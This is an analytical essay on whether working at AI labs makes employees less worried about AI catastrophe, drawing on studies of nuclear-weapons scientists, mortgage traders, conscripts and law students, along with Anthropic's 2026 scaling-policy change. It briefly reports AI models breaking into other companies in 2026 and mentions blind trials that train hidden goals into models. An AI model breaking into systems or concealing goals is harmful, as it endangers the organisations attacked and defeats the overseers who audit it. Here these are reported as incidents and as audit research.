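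Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can elect and remove most of the board. Anthropic keeps shares away from the trustees, who are meant to be "financially disinterested". The company evidently thinks that people without a financial stake judge some questions better. The same reasoning seems to apply to the researchers whose test results the trustees depend on.

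An Anthropic employee who holds equity disagreed with the critic. They said they almost never think about the effect on their own shares when they argue inside the company for something that would cost it money. They thought other things biased them more, such as their friends at work, a secure and prestigious job, the pleasure of being in the know and a reluctance to hurt people's feelings. They thought the shares accounted for only a tiny part of their total bias. They had also made a binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity.

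Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that money has no effect. The employee accepted that outsiders had no particular reason to believe them. The lawsuit experiment supports the commenter, because the students' guesses favoured their own side even though they could earn a bonus for accuracy. But it doesn't show that the employee is wrong about which bias is larger.

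The commenter who wanted people to plan for the bias of like-minded colleagues mentioned an argument from a previous discussion that such colleagues distort judgement more than shares do. They thought this might be true, but concluded that people should refuse the shares as well. That is sensible if refusing costs little, but if it means giving up $10 million, much of which might have gone to good causes, it matters a great deal whether the shares account for half of the bias or a fiftieth.

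The effect of owning shares is also hard to separate from the influence of colleagues, because the colleagues own shares too. An employee who refuses equity still works with people who would lose a lot of money if the company slowed down. If owning shares makes those people less worried about AI risk, they may make her less worried too.

Owning shares can also affect how much other people trust an employee's warnings. A shareholder who calls for a delay can tell colleagues that she would lose as much money as they would, which may persuade them. This works less well on the public, because many outsiders assume that talk of extinction is good for business. They find a warning easier to believe when it comes from someone with no shares.

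Samuel Marks says senior staff are more concerned, which is weak evidence against a large effect of shares, since early employees tend to hold the most. But early employees were probably more worried than later recruits when they arrived. A better test would compare people who joined Anthropic in the months just before and just after a jump in its valuation. The two groups would have many of the same colleagues, but the earlier group's options would be worth much more. If shares make people complacent, the earlier group's concern should have fallen further since they joined. If concern changed by the same amount in both groups, their colleagues or the evidence they all saw would be a likelier explanation.

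## What happened to beliefs in other contested professions?

Nobody has run a comparison like that at an AI lab, but researchers have studied other people whose work many outsiders consider dangerous or wrong, from bomb designers to mortgage traders. These studies give some idea of how a job can affect people's beliefs, and a few partly separate the job's effect from what people already believed when they arrived. They don't show how common drift is at AI labs.

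### Feeling at ease with the bomb

In 1987 the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, moved to Livermore, a small California town with one of the two American laboratories that design them. He told the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott in 2008 that he spent two years living with lab employees, went to church every Sunday and joined the lab's basketball and baseball teams. *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002) reports that he asked the people he interviewed to introduce him to others. He recorded more than 100 interviews, according to MIT News' *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed*. His book about the lab, *Nuclear Rites*, came out in 1996.

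Gusterson had expected to meet Reagan Republicans, but he also found many Democrats, and some of the scientists had protested against the Vietnam War or campaigned for civil rights. About three-quarters of the people he interviewed were active Christians. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that, whatever their politics, they didn't fear the weapons they designed and were quite sure that nobody would ever use them.

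He thought the lab produced much of this ease. In a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, he writes that the lab "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements" as it turns newcomers into weapons scientists. Secrecy was part of this. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) describes scientists who couldn't discuss their work even with their spouses, and who watched their own behaviour for anything suspicious, such as going to a peace meeting. They also used language that distanced them from death, calling a bomb a "device" and describing its victims as "carbonized" rather than incinerated.

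The nuclear tests mattered most. A leading designer might spend 18 months preparing for a single explosion. Gusterson told Dreifus that when the bomb went off as predicted, the designers convinced themselves that they controlled the weapons rather than the other way round. Their sense of control seems to have extended to whether a government would one day use the bomb, but a successful test is evidence only that the bomb works.

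The variety of political views makes it unlikely that the lab simply hired hawks. Selection is still possible, because people who expected a nuclear war may not have applied, whatever their politics. One of the former Vietnam protesters had decided the work was morally acceptable before he started. He finished his studies when physics jobs were scarce, and reasoned that nuclear weapons save lives by deterring war, while conventional weapons actually kill people. Donald King, an administrator who quit the lab and joined the anti-nuclear movement, told Gusterson that most employees had come for the work and the pay and had never thought much about its morality. If King was right, the lab mostly gave views to people who had none, which is easier than changing the mind of somebody who has worried about AI for ten years.

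A warhead designer whom Gusterson calls Sylvia is a closer match for someone who joins an AI lab worried about risk. Her aunt had seen the bombing of Hiroshima and suffered radiation sickness. According to a course page from McMaster University, Sylvia took the job partly because she feared big weapons and wanted to see for herself what was going on. When Gusterson met her, she opposed a halt to nuclear tests because she thought it would make existing weapons less predictable. She may have absorbed the lab's view or learned something about how warheads age.

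Nobody can tell which, because Gusterson met her only after she had joined. The main weakness of his research is that he had no record of what the scientists thought before the lab hired them, and no similar group of physicists who had gone elsewhere to compare them with. He also couldn't watch them at work. Yee (1998), in a review that shares the book's title, *Nuclear Rites*, points out that secrecy forced him to rely on interviews.

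Gusterson's own earlier views are much better known. He arrived afraid of nuclear war and had nightmares about it. By 2002 he had "absorbed the weapons scientists' sense of ease with the bomb" and the nightmares had stopped. He was there as a researcher, with no weapons career to protect, so pay and prospects don't explain the change, though the end of the Cold War might. His political opinions seem to have changed much less. In 2008 he still told Caldicott that the United States and Russia were by far the worst violators of the treaty that commits them to disarm, and he rejected the weapons scientists' belief that the world could not get rid of nuclear weapons. Living among people who were comfortable with a danger may have calmed him without changing what he wanted governments to do about it.

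The lab's staff also changed their minds together when the lab's situation changed. In the late 1980s, Livermore insisted that nobody could trust ageing weapons without testing some of them, and only one of its scientists, Ray Kidder, publicly disagreed. The United States stopped testing in 1992. The next year, the director of one of the weapons labs said the labs could manage without tests if they received as much money as before. Gusterson writes in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* that within a decade Livermore went from calling tests essential to calling them unnecessary, and built a consensus among its staff around the new position.

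This change in belief was convenient, since the programme that replaced testing started at $4.5 billion a year. But the money also bought lasers and supercomputers that could simulate parts of an explosion, which gave the staff some new evidence. Some of the shift may also have come from younger scientists replacing older ones, who in 1996 still thought the only way to test a bomb was to explode it. Gusterson's account gives some reason to expect AI lab employees to come to agree with whatever their company decides about slowing down, whether or not it does.

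### The mortgage traders who bought more houses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans and sold investors a share of the repayments, a practice called securitisation. Many people later assumed that the staff who did this had seen the crash coming and carried on for the bonuses. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by checking what those staff did with their own homes, since anyone who expects house prices to collapse should at least avoid buying a second house.

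"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" examined the property records from 2000 to 2010 of 400 mid-level securitisation staff, drawn from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference in Las Vegas. It compared them with 400 analysts who covered large companies outside homebuilding and 400 lawyers of similar age and location who didn't specialise in property. The analysts are the more useful comparison because they had also chosen careers in finance and received growing pay during the boom.

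The securitisation staff didn't sell their homes early. In 2005, close to the peak, they bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of 12 purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers, though the difference from the lawyers could be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the securitisation staff's returns over the whole period were 4.5 percentage points lower than the analysts'. Within the securitisation group, those who sold mortgage investments traded their own homes less successfully than those who bought such investments, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the sellers had known the loans were bad.

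So most of these people probably believed in the boom. It is less clear that their jobs made them believe in it, because people who were optimistic about housing may have been more likely to go into mortgages. Two results suggest that this difference in who entered the field isn't the whole explanation. Among people at the same 19 firms, securitisation staff still bought more homes than analysts in several of the years studied. After Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and for who already owned several homes, the two groups bought at similar rates in 2000 and 2001, and a clear gap first appeared in 2002. However, the researchers selected people by the job they held in 2006, and some may not have worked in mortgages in 2000.

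Higher incomes could also explain some of the buying. Among home buyers, the securitisation staff's average income was 37% higher during the boom than before it, compared with 16% for the analysts. Cheng and colleagues found little evidence that the staff had bought cautiously relative to their incomes, though the income data were patchy. They also couldn't tell whether anyone had bet against the housing market in other ways.

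The study's biggest weakness for this question is that a house purchase shows what someone expected but not why. Cheng and colleagues accept that a perfectly rational person with the same information might have missed the bubble. The staff may have deceived themselves, as theories of groupthink predict, or made the same honest mistake as most of the country.

Their mistake is still relevant to AI labs. An employee who says her company's next model will be safe may well mean it, and may be willing to bet her own savings on it, but her sincerity is weak evidence that she is right.

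### What soldiers were like before they enlisted

The study with the best design is about personality. Until 2011, young German men had to do military service unless they objected on grounds of conscience and did civilian service instead. In *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (2012), Joshua Jackson, Felix Thoemmes and colleagues gave young men personality tests at school, before either kind of service, and again about two years later. They matched 241 soldiers with 628 civilians who had given similar answers on the first test. A similar design would be close to ideal for studying lab employees.

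Before they joined, the men who chose the army already worried less, were less open to new experiences and were less agreeable, meaning less warm and cooperative. The difference in agreeableness was about 0.29 standard deviations. *Be all you can be* (Fradera, 2012) reports that both matched groups then became more agreeable, as people of that age usually do, but the civilians gained 0.32 standard deviations and the soldiers only 0.21. The gap that opened during those years was therefore 0.11 standard deviations, well under half the size of the initial difference.

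The soldiers were still slightly less agreeable four years later, when many had gone to university or found jobs, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Does The Military Make The Man*.

Both groups also became calmer and more conscientious, by similar amounts. Without the civilians for comparison, a researcher could easily have concluded that the army had made the soldiers more mature.

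A later study supports the finding about who enlists but not the one about how service changes people. *Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2015) used a national survey that tested 129 men in 2005 and 2009, before and after their service. The future soldiers were again less agreeable beforehand, by 0.33 standard deviations. But neither group's agreeableness changed significantly, and the soldiers' average rose slightly while the civilians' fell. With so few men and only three questions about each trait, the survey could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Jackson found. However, its men came from all over Germany and had every level of schooling, while Jackson's had all attended academic secondary schools in a single state.

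Personality is a poor substitute for beliefs about risk. One good conversation can lower a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 30% to 10% in an afternoon, but their warmth towards other people rarely changes so fast. Most of these conscripts also served for only nine months. The small effect therefore doesn't show that a lab job would have a small effect on beliefs. It is better evidence that most of the difference between people in two professions can exist before they start work.

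### Keeping the ideals but changing the job

Many students start law school wanting to help poor people or protect the environment, but join a commercial firm when they finish. *Law Student Idealism and Job Choice* (Erlanger, Cahill and colleagues, 1996) followed the University of Wisconsin's law class of 1976. In the summer of 1973, before their first class, the students described the job they wanted. They answered further questionnaires in 1975 and 1985.

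Of the 128 graduates with usable answers, just over half had mentioned work for social reform, but only 17 of the 128 (13%) took a first job in legal aid, as a public defender or at a nonprofit. Even among those who had wanted almost nothing but reform work, the share was only 26%. By 1985, 14 of the 17 had left such jobs, and only two other graduates had moved into them.

Lost idealism is only one possible explanation for these numbers. Public-interest jobs were scarce, and many students had listed reform work alongside ordinary legal jobs, so they may never have been strongly committed to it. Erlanger and colleagues also warn that people who left may have kept serving poor clients in private practice. The sample was small, came from one university and included only white students, because few others had answered the questionnaires.

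An earlier paper on the same class, *Socialization Effects of Professional School* (Erlanger and Klegon, 1978), looked at attitudes directly and found that they had changed during law school, but much less than law school's critics had claimed. Most of the students who had wanted to do reform work ended up in other jobs, even though the class's attitudes had shifted only modestly.

Later interviews suggest how this happens. *Drifting Law Students*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, draws on 153 interviews and reports that many students kept calling themselves public-interest lawyers while they applied to large firms. Other students do seem to change what they want. The sociologist Robert Granfield met a Harvard student who had planned to work on health care for the elderly. Near the end of her degree, she told him she was going to Wall Street and that there was nothing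 she would rather do.

Students' actions before law school predicted their job choices better than what they said they wanted. Among students interested in reform work, 35% of those who had joined a demonstration at college took a public-interest job, and none of the others did. Students who worked in law school programmes with a social purpose were also more likely to take such jobs (39% against 16%), though with so few people this could be chance. If the difference is real, like-minded colleagues may help people stick to their plans, or the most committed students may have been the ones who joined the programmes.

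People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have collected similar figures about themselves. In *Empirical data on value drift*, Savoie (2018) grouped people by whether they gave about 10% or 50% to the cause, and reported that roughly half of the people in both groups had drifted away over five years. He counted only changes large enough for him to notice. Nobody had moved from the lower group to the higher one. Most of those who drifted had been very confident that they would stay altruistic. Their reasons varied, but many had started a job, moved to another city, married or had children.

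Savoie's "value drift" is broader than drift as this report uses the word. It can include a new parent who stops volunteering without changing her mind about the cause. *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift*, a reply to Savoie's post, separates changes in people's values from changes in their circumstances that make those values harder to act on. Savoie's figures combine the two. They measure involvement, so they can't show how many people stopped believing in the cause.

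Later figures don't settle this. Todd (2020), in *Review of 'value drift' estimates, and several new estimates*, compiled several and warned that comparing them can be misleading because people in some samples were much more committed than those in others. Jurczyk (2019), in *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, interviewed 18 members of the community, and most said they hadn't drifted much. Those who had drifted often blamed burnout, competing values or losing touch with the community. But people who have left a movement completely are less likely to be included in interviews with its members.

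Even so, Savoie's estimate is useful as a rough baseline. Suppose 100 people join AI labs to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and after five years 50 of them have largely stopped trying. If half of similar people elsewhere also give up within five years, the jobs may have made no difference.

### How AI labs differ from these workplaces

Livermore and the mortgage business are the most useful comparisons because staff in both could misjudge a danger. Both differ from a safety-focused AI lab in several ways that affect how likely employees' beliefs are to drift.

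| | Livermore | Mortgage securitisation | Safety-focused AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the employer admit the danger? | It knows what the bombs can do, but expects nobody to use them | Some executives denied it | Yes, including the risk of extinction |
| Would staff suffer the harm? | Yes, in a nuclear war | Yes, through their homes and jobs | Yes, in a catastrophe |
| Can staff leave easily? | No, because secrecy makes their experience hard to show | Unclear | Usually, though they may lose shares |
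| How soon does evidence arrive? | Within hours about a bomb, perhaps never about deterrence | Within a few years | Within months about current models, perhaps too late about superintelligence |

In August 2007, an executive at the insurer AIG said he could hardly imagine his company losing a single dollar on its mortgage deals. A newcomer who believed her bosses there would have thought there was nothing to worry about, whereas a newcomer to Anthropic who adopts Dario Amodei's views will take the chance of a catastrophe seriously. So the mortgage case doesn't predict that staff at safety-focused labs will overlook the danger.

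Livermore is a better comparison because its scientists knew that their weapons could destroy cities. They had come to believe that building them was right and that people like themselves could control them. A lab employee could likewise keep the same estimate of the risk while growing more certain that her company is the right one to build the technology. Jacob Coxon described much the same attitude at Anthropic.

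The mortgage traders are good evidence against relying on the argument that lab employees have every reason to judge the risk accurately because they would die in a catastrophe too. The traders had large sums of their own at stake and could have protected themselves by not buying a second home, yet on average they bought more than the analysts. A lab employee has even less to gain from being right, because she can't protect herself that way.

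AI researchers can usually find another job more easily than Livermore's weapons scientists could. Gusterson said the weapons scientists had "really mortgaged their careers to American national defense", since they might not be able to show another employer what they had done. Someone in that position has a strong motive to believe that the work is good. An AI researcher who becomes uncomfortable can more easily leave, so she has less need to talk herself out of her discomfort. The motive may be stronger if she has millions of dollars in shares that she can't yet keep or sell. But being able to leave easily also makes attrition more likely.

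Quick feedback is a reason to expect lab employees to become less concerned about AI risk, at least in years when results are good. Bomb designers got quick, impressive feedback about the part of the problem they controlled, and it made them confident about a part they didn't control. AI researchers are in a similar position when a new model does well in safety tests, because the results are much stronger evidence about that model than about a superintelligent one. Jan Leike made this distinction when he wrote that the harder problem was still unsolved, but his colleagues may not all do so.

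AI tests also go wrong in ways that are hard to ignore. By the 1980s, bomb tests took place underground, and the designers saw only needles flickering on a screen at the moment of the explosion. Gusterson also interviewed three scientists who had watched earlier explosions above ground. One was enthusiastic, one had misgivings from then on, and one was so terrified that he wet himself and eventually gave up weapons work. AI lab employees who saw their models break into other companies in 2026 had a milder version of that experience, and some of them became more worried. If such incidents continue, employees at AI labs should drift towards calm less than those at Livermore did.

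The findings on law graduates and effective altruists give little reason to expect that lab employees will stop believing in AI risk. They do suggest that many will do less about it than they had planned, perhaps while still describing themselves in the same terms. The findings on German soldiers are weak evidence in either direction, because nine months of service is much shorter than a career and agreeableness is very different from an opinion about extinction.

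## How likely is a complete reversal?

A complete reversal means going from thinking a lab takes AI risk too lightly to thinking the risk deserves little attention. None of the well-known people who changed their minds at a lab went that far, though someone who did would have little reason to announce it. 80,000 Hours thinks a reversal is unlikely because the leading companies are "at least somewhat concerned". This assumes that staff share the concern their company expresses, and that newcomers who adopt their colleagues' views will therefore stay concerned.

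### What averaging with colleagues would do

Suppose that each year a person moves a fifth of the way from her own estimate of the risk towards her colleagues' average. The fifth is an invented figure, because nobody has measured the real one, and the model ignores evidence, money and friends outside work. After t years, her estimate is

c + (s − c) × 0.8^t

where s is her starting estimate and c is her colleagues' average. If she starts at 25%, this gives:

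| Colleagues' average | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27.4% | 29.5% |
| 10% | 17.7% | 11.6% |
| 1% | 13.3% | 3.6% |

Worried colleagues limit how far her concern can fall through imitation. However long she stays among people who average 10%, imitating them can't take her below 10%, which is far from dismissing the risk. The limit is the same if people influence each other faster. If she moved half of the way toward their average each year, she would be at 11.9% after three years but would never fall below 10%.

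If her colleagues averaged 1%, she could eventually reverse her view just by fitting in. How soon depends heavily on how fast she moves toward their average, and the yearly rate used here is invented. She would take about 14 years to reach 2% if she closed a fifth of the remaining gap each year, but less than five if she closed half of it.

Her choice of team could affect her estimate more than her choice of lab, because she is influenced by the people she talks to, and their average may be very different from the company's. Suppose two people join the same lab on the same day, both with an estimate of 25%. If one works with safety researchers who average 30% and the other with a sales team that averages 1%, the first will become slightly more worried, while the second's estimate will nearly halve in three years.

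The floor also moves if her colleagues' average changes. Suppose the average is 10% in her first year, 8% in her second and 6% from then on, because the lab keeps hiring people who worry less. After three years her estimate is 16.6%, only about one percentage point lower than if the average had stayed at 10%. But after ten years it is 8.2% instead of 11.6%, and still falling.

Something like this could be happening at Anthropic, where most of the staff arrived recently. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that includes both effective altruists and people hoping to profit from its share listing. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months. If people like them stop applying, the average concern among its staff will probably fall. However,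 the break-ins of summer 2026 may have raised it.

The floor only limits the effect of imitation. An employee's concern could still fall below her colleagues' average because she has millions of dollars in shares, or because a run of good test results reassures her more than it reassures them. The model therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one 80,000 Hours draws: someone who works among worried people is unlikely to stop worrying just by copying them.

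### Whether colleagues feel what their company says

A company can publish warnings about extinction while most of its staff rarely think about it. Jacob Coxon worked for two labs that publicly acknowledge the risk, but he found that "the stakes are well-understood" at only one of them, Anthropic, as quoted in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

If he is right, OpenAI's public statements make the floor there look higher than it is. For example, the staff on one team might answer 10% in a survey, but plan, joke and argue as if the risk were 3%. A newcomer who starts at 25% and absorbs their everyday behavior would be at 14.3% after three years, rather than the 17.7% implied by their survey answer.

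The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade AI companies, gives another reason for doubt. It found that reassuring messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation, and it called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

But there is evidence that many lab employees do feel the concern. Jasmine Sun heard it in private conversations. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% under his own name and without being asked. Coxon's comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because he spent only four months at Anthropic and worked on pretraining at both companies. Still, he had little reason to flatter Anthropic in a post explaining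 why he was leaving.

He was himself alarmed after years at OpenAI, which partly answers this objection. Some colleagues don't feel the concern their company expresses, which makes a reversal possible but doesn't make it likely.

### The argument from less careful rivals

An employee can keep believing that AI might kill everyone while doing less and less about it, if she also believes that a less careful company would otherwise build the same AI.

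Suppose an employee puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if her own lab builds superintelligence first and 20% if a rival does, and thinks each is equally likely to be first. The overall risk is 15%. She expects a six-month pause to cut the risk from her lab's system to 5%, but also to reduce the lab's chance of being first to 30%. The overall risk would then be 15.5%, so she opposes the pause.

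If she doubled her estimates of all these risks, she would still oppose the pause, because the overall risk would be 31% with it and 30% without it. Her decision depends on how much safer her lab is than its rivals.

The argument is also very sensitive to guesses. If her lab published its extra safety work and rivals copied enough of it to lower their risk from 20% to 18%, a pause would reduce the overall risk from 15% to 14.1%, and she should support it. Nobody can check in advance how much rivals would copy, so an employee or a company that would rather not pause can easily choose a guess that suits them.

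### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's change of policy in 2026 is the best-documented case of a lab loosening a commitment while continuing to say that the danger is serious. In September 2023, the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out stricter safeguards for more capable models. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. But a footnote in the policy's second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

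On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released a third version without the pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, the company's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

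These reasons rested on Anthropic's belief that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

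Holden Karnofsky had pushed for about a year to rewrite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and he led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that the aim was mainly to fix flaws in the policy's design, and that he wasn't responding to a new view of how dangerous current models are. So Anthropic changed its commitments without announcing any change in how seriously it took the risk.

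Karnofsky also says that under the old pledge, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down, at great cost, if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think this led to any unreasonable decisions, but he wished the pressure weren't there. His account is unusually direct evidence that people at a lab can feel pressure to reach reassuring conclusions about risk.

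Removing the pledge should make it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model is dangerous. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, and Karnofsky expects the reports to be more honest because an alarming conclusion no longer forces a pause. The drawback is that Anthropic could now report that a model is dangerous and continue anyway.

Critics objected mostly to the broken promise. In the replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, one commenter said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepted that there was probably some truth in such claims but was surprised that he had seen so few details about who had promised what. A third commenter was astonished that so few people mentioned money, since Amodei was about to become a billionaire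 and Karnofsky was about to become one through his marriage.

Other critics were gentler about how Anthropic did it. Zvi Mowshowitz (cited earlier as thezvi) wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that breaking the commitments officially showed more integrity than "silently breaking them later". Williams and Freund were negative at first, and worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They ended up more positive, partly because they had never expected it to pause and partly because it hadn't lowered any existing safeguard.

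In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and says it "is not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. But the critics are right that the company weakened its promise just as its models were becoming more dangerous.

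An employee who joined in 2024 partly because of the pledge could object to the change, resign or accept the company's reasons. She could do any of these without changing her estimate of the risk.

None of this makes a complete reversal more likely, and the argument about rivals might be correct. Many people accept that argument before they join a lab, since those who reject it mostly stay away, so the job may not be what changes their behaviour. The argument also doesn't determine what a worried person will do. Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but one left the industry and the other stayed.

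The companies haven't always followed this argument. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, then resumed under tighter controls. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. She reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so slowing down doesn't always cost employees money.

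Six weeks is far shorter than the pauses critics want, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

### When a small change is enough

A change of view can matter even if it falls well short of a reversal. Suppose an employee will object to a risky release only if she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% or more. She starts at 25% among colleagues who average 10%, and each year she closes a fifth of the remaining gap. After two years she is at 19.6%, so she no longer objects, although she is still about twice as worried as her colleagues and would honestly tell a friend that the job had hardly changed her.

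Suppose a more pessimistic colleague with the same rule starts at 60% and falls to about 36% after three years. Her estimate has dropped by 24 points, more than four times as much, but she still objects to every risky release.

Hardly anyone has such an exact rule. People decide whether to object by looking at the particular release, their trust in the managers involved and whether anybody else will support them. A vague rule may be even easier to weaken, because the person can relax it without noticing. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports a similar worry about Anthropic's new policy from Chris Painter, who directs METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a series of small rationalisations leads the company to do something it would once have condemned. People noticed when Anthropic's pledge disappeared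 because it was in writing, but most employees never write down what would make them resign, so a change in their standards is easier to miss.

A better reply is that she may have been too worried to begin with, in which case some of her old objections may have been mistaken. But she can't tell whether this is true from how much her views have changed.

### How the labs compare in late 2026

A job applicant can't see her future colleagues' average estimate, so she has to rely on rougher signs, such as what a company and its leaders say about catastrophe and what the company pays people to do about it. The grades below come from the July 2026 edition of the index. The Future of Life Institute also compiled most of the statements, in late 2025.

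| Lab | What it and its leaders say | What it funds or does | Overall grade | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regularly warn of extreme risks | Is moving more than 100 extra staff to safety and security; dropped its pledge to pause | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | Calls the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic; Altman's tone has varied | Tests for a broad range of risks and uses outside testers; leaders can overrule its safety advisers | C | D+ |
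| Google DeepMind | Its leaders often discuss extreme risks; Google's leaders don't | Has extended its safety rules to misalignment and internal use; unclear who could halt a release | C | D |
| Meta | Rarely discuss extreme risks | Has published safety rules that cover loss of control; has suppressed dissent | D+ | F |
| xAI | The company says little; Elon Musk has warned of AI risk for years | No sign of a meaningful safety team | F | F |

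xAI is the clearest example of why a leader's stated concern isn't enough. In 2024 Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%, which is similar to the estimates of some of Anthropic's most worried employees. But the panel found no evidence that his company had a meaningful safety team. A newcomer who wants worried colleagues at xAI might struggle to find any, whatever its founder thinks.

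Meta's leaders have said less about extinction than Musk, and Mark Zuckerberg has described deception by AI as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks". Yet Meta does more about safety than xAI and gets a better overall grade. Some of its employees also signed the July statement, so a worried newcomer there would have some colleagues who share her concern. She might find it harder to speak up, because Meta has enforced an agreement that bars people from disparaging it, a practice the panel criticised.

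The three highest-ranked labs count as safety-focused, but it is easy to exaggerate how much they differ from the others. The Future of Life Institute gave no company better than a D+ for existential safety. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

These grades measure what companies do and disclose, not what their employees believe. The panel's evidence ended on 3 June, before the July statement and Anthropic's delay. The institute isn't neutral, since it exists to reduce large-scale risks such as those from AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic. A panel less worried about AI might have graded more generously.

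The comparison suggests that imitation is least likely to produce a complete reversal at Anthropic and more likely to do so at Meta or xAI. A newcomer to OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have to ask about the particular team. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, credits it with a "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate) safety culture" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

### A ranking of the outcomes

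The ranking below is a judgement. It concerns someone who is already worried about AI risk, joins a safety-focused lab and stays for about five years. It compares her with how worried she would have been after five years in a similar job elsewhere, such as at a university. From most to least likely, the outcomes are:

1. A moderate softening. Colleagues, shares and the argument about rivals often push in this direction. The change will probably be larger in what she is willing to give up than in her estimate of the risk, as it was for many law graduates who kept their ideals but took other jobs.
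2. Little or no change. Many of her colleagues will be worried too, and the study of German soldiers is a reminder that much of the difference between professions can exist before anyone starts work.
3. Rising concern. She will see failures that outsiders don't, and David Robinson's case shows that this can move even a sceptic. But much of the alarm of 2026 spread outside the labs as well, so she would probably have felt some of it anywhere.
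4. A complete reversal. This is much less likely than the others, with a chance of perhaps less than one in twenty. She would have to end up far less worried than most of the people around her, or work on a team where hardly anyone is worried.

The first two outcomes are close in likelihood, and new evidence could easily swap their order. The order would also change if she were compared with herself on her first day at the lab. After a year like 2026, rising concern might then come first.

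## How can someone tell learning from drift?

Joe Carlsmith, who had warned that working at Anthropic might distort his views, felt lucky to have worked out and published his main beliefs about AI before joining. He also planned to keep in touch with people who saw the subject differently. But he wouldn't promise that his views would never move towards his colleagues', because he didn't think he had strong enough reason to distrust in advance whatever he might conclude there.

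Internal test results can give an employee good reasons to worry less, and she can't learn from them if she decides beforehand to discount every change of mind. But trusting every change leaves her with no protection against drift, because a belief she has drifted into feels just as well founded as one she has learned.

Nor can she simply treat becoming less worried as a warning sign. Suppose an invented employee, Ruth, joins a lab thinking there is a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe. The lab is about to run blind trials, in which one team secretly trains a hidden goal into a model and another team tries to find it. Ruth thinks the second team has a 95% chance of succeeding if AI will turn out safe, but only a 60% chance if it is heading for catastrophe. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, success should lower her estimate to

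(0.25 × 0.60) ÷ (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

If the trials fail, her estimate of the risk should rise to about 73%. On her figures they have an 86% chance of success, so she will probably become less worried, with good reason.

However, her average estimate after the trials, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still 25%. If she had expected the trials to lower it on average, she should have lowered it already. So if Ruth predicts that three years at the lab will leave her at 20% on average, she is predicting five points of drift. Adding those points back later would correct for the drift only if she had guessed its size correctly.

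### When the cause of a belief is a reason to doubt it

A debunking argument criticizes a belief on the basis of what explains it. *Debunking arguments* (Korman, 2019) finds such arguments in disputes about morality, religion, mathematics and many other subjects. Two examples about AI risk are "You only think AI is safe because you work at a lab" and "You only think it will kill us because all your friends do."

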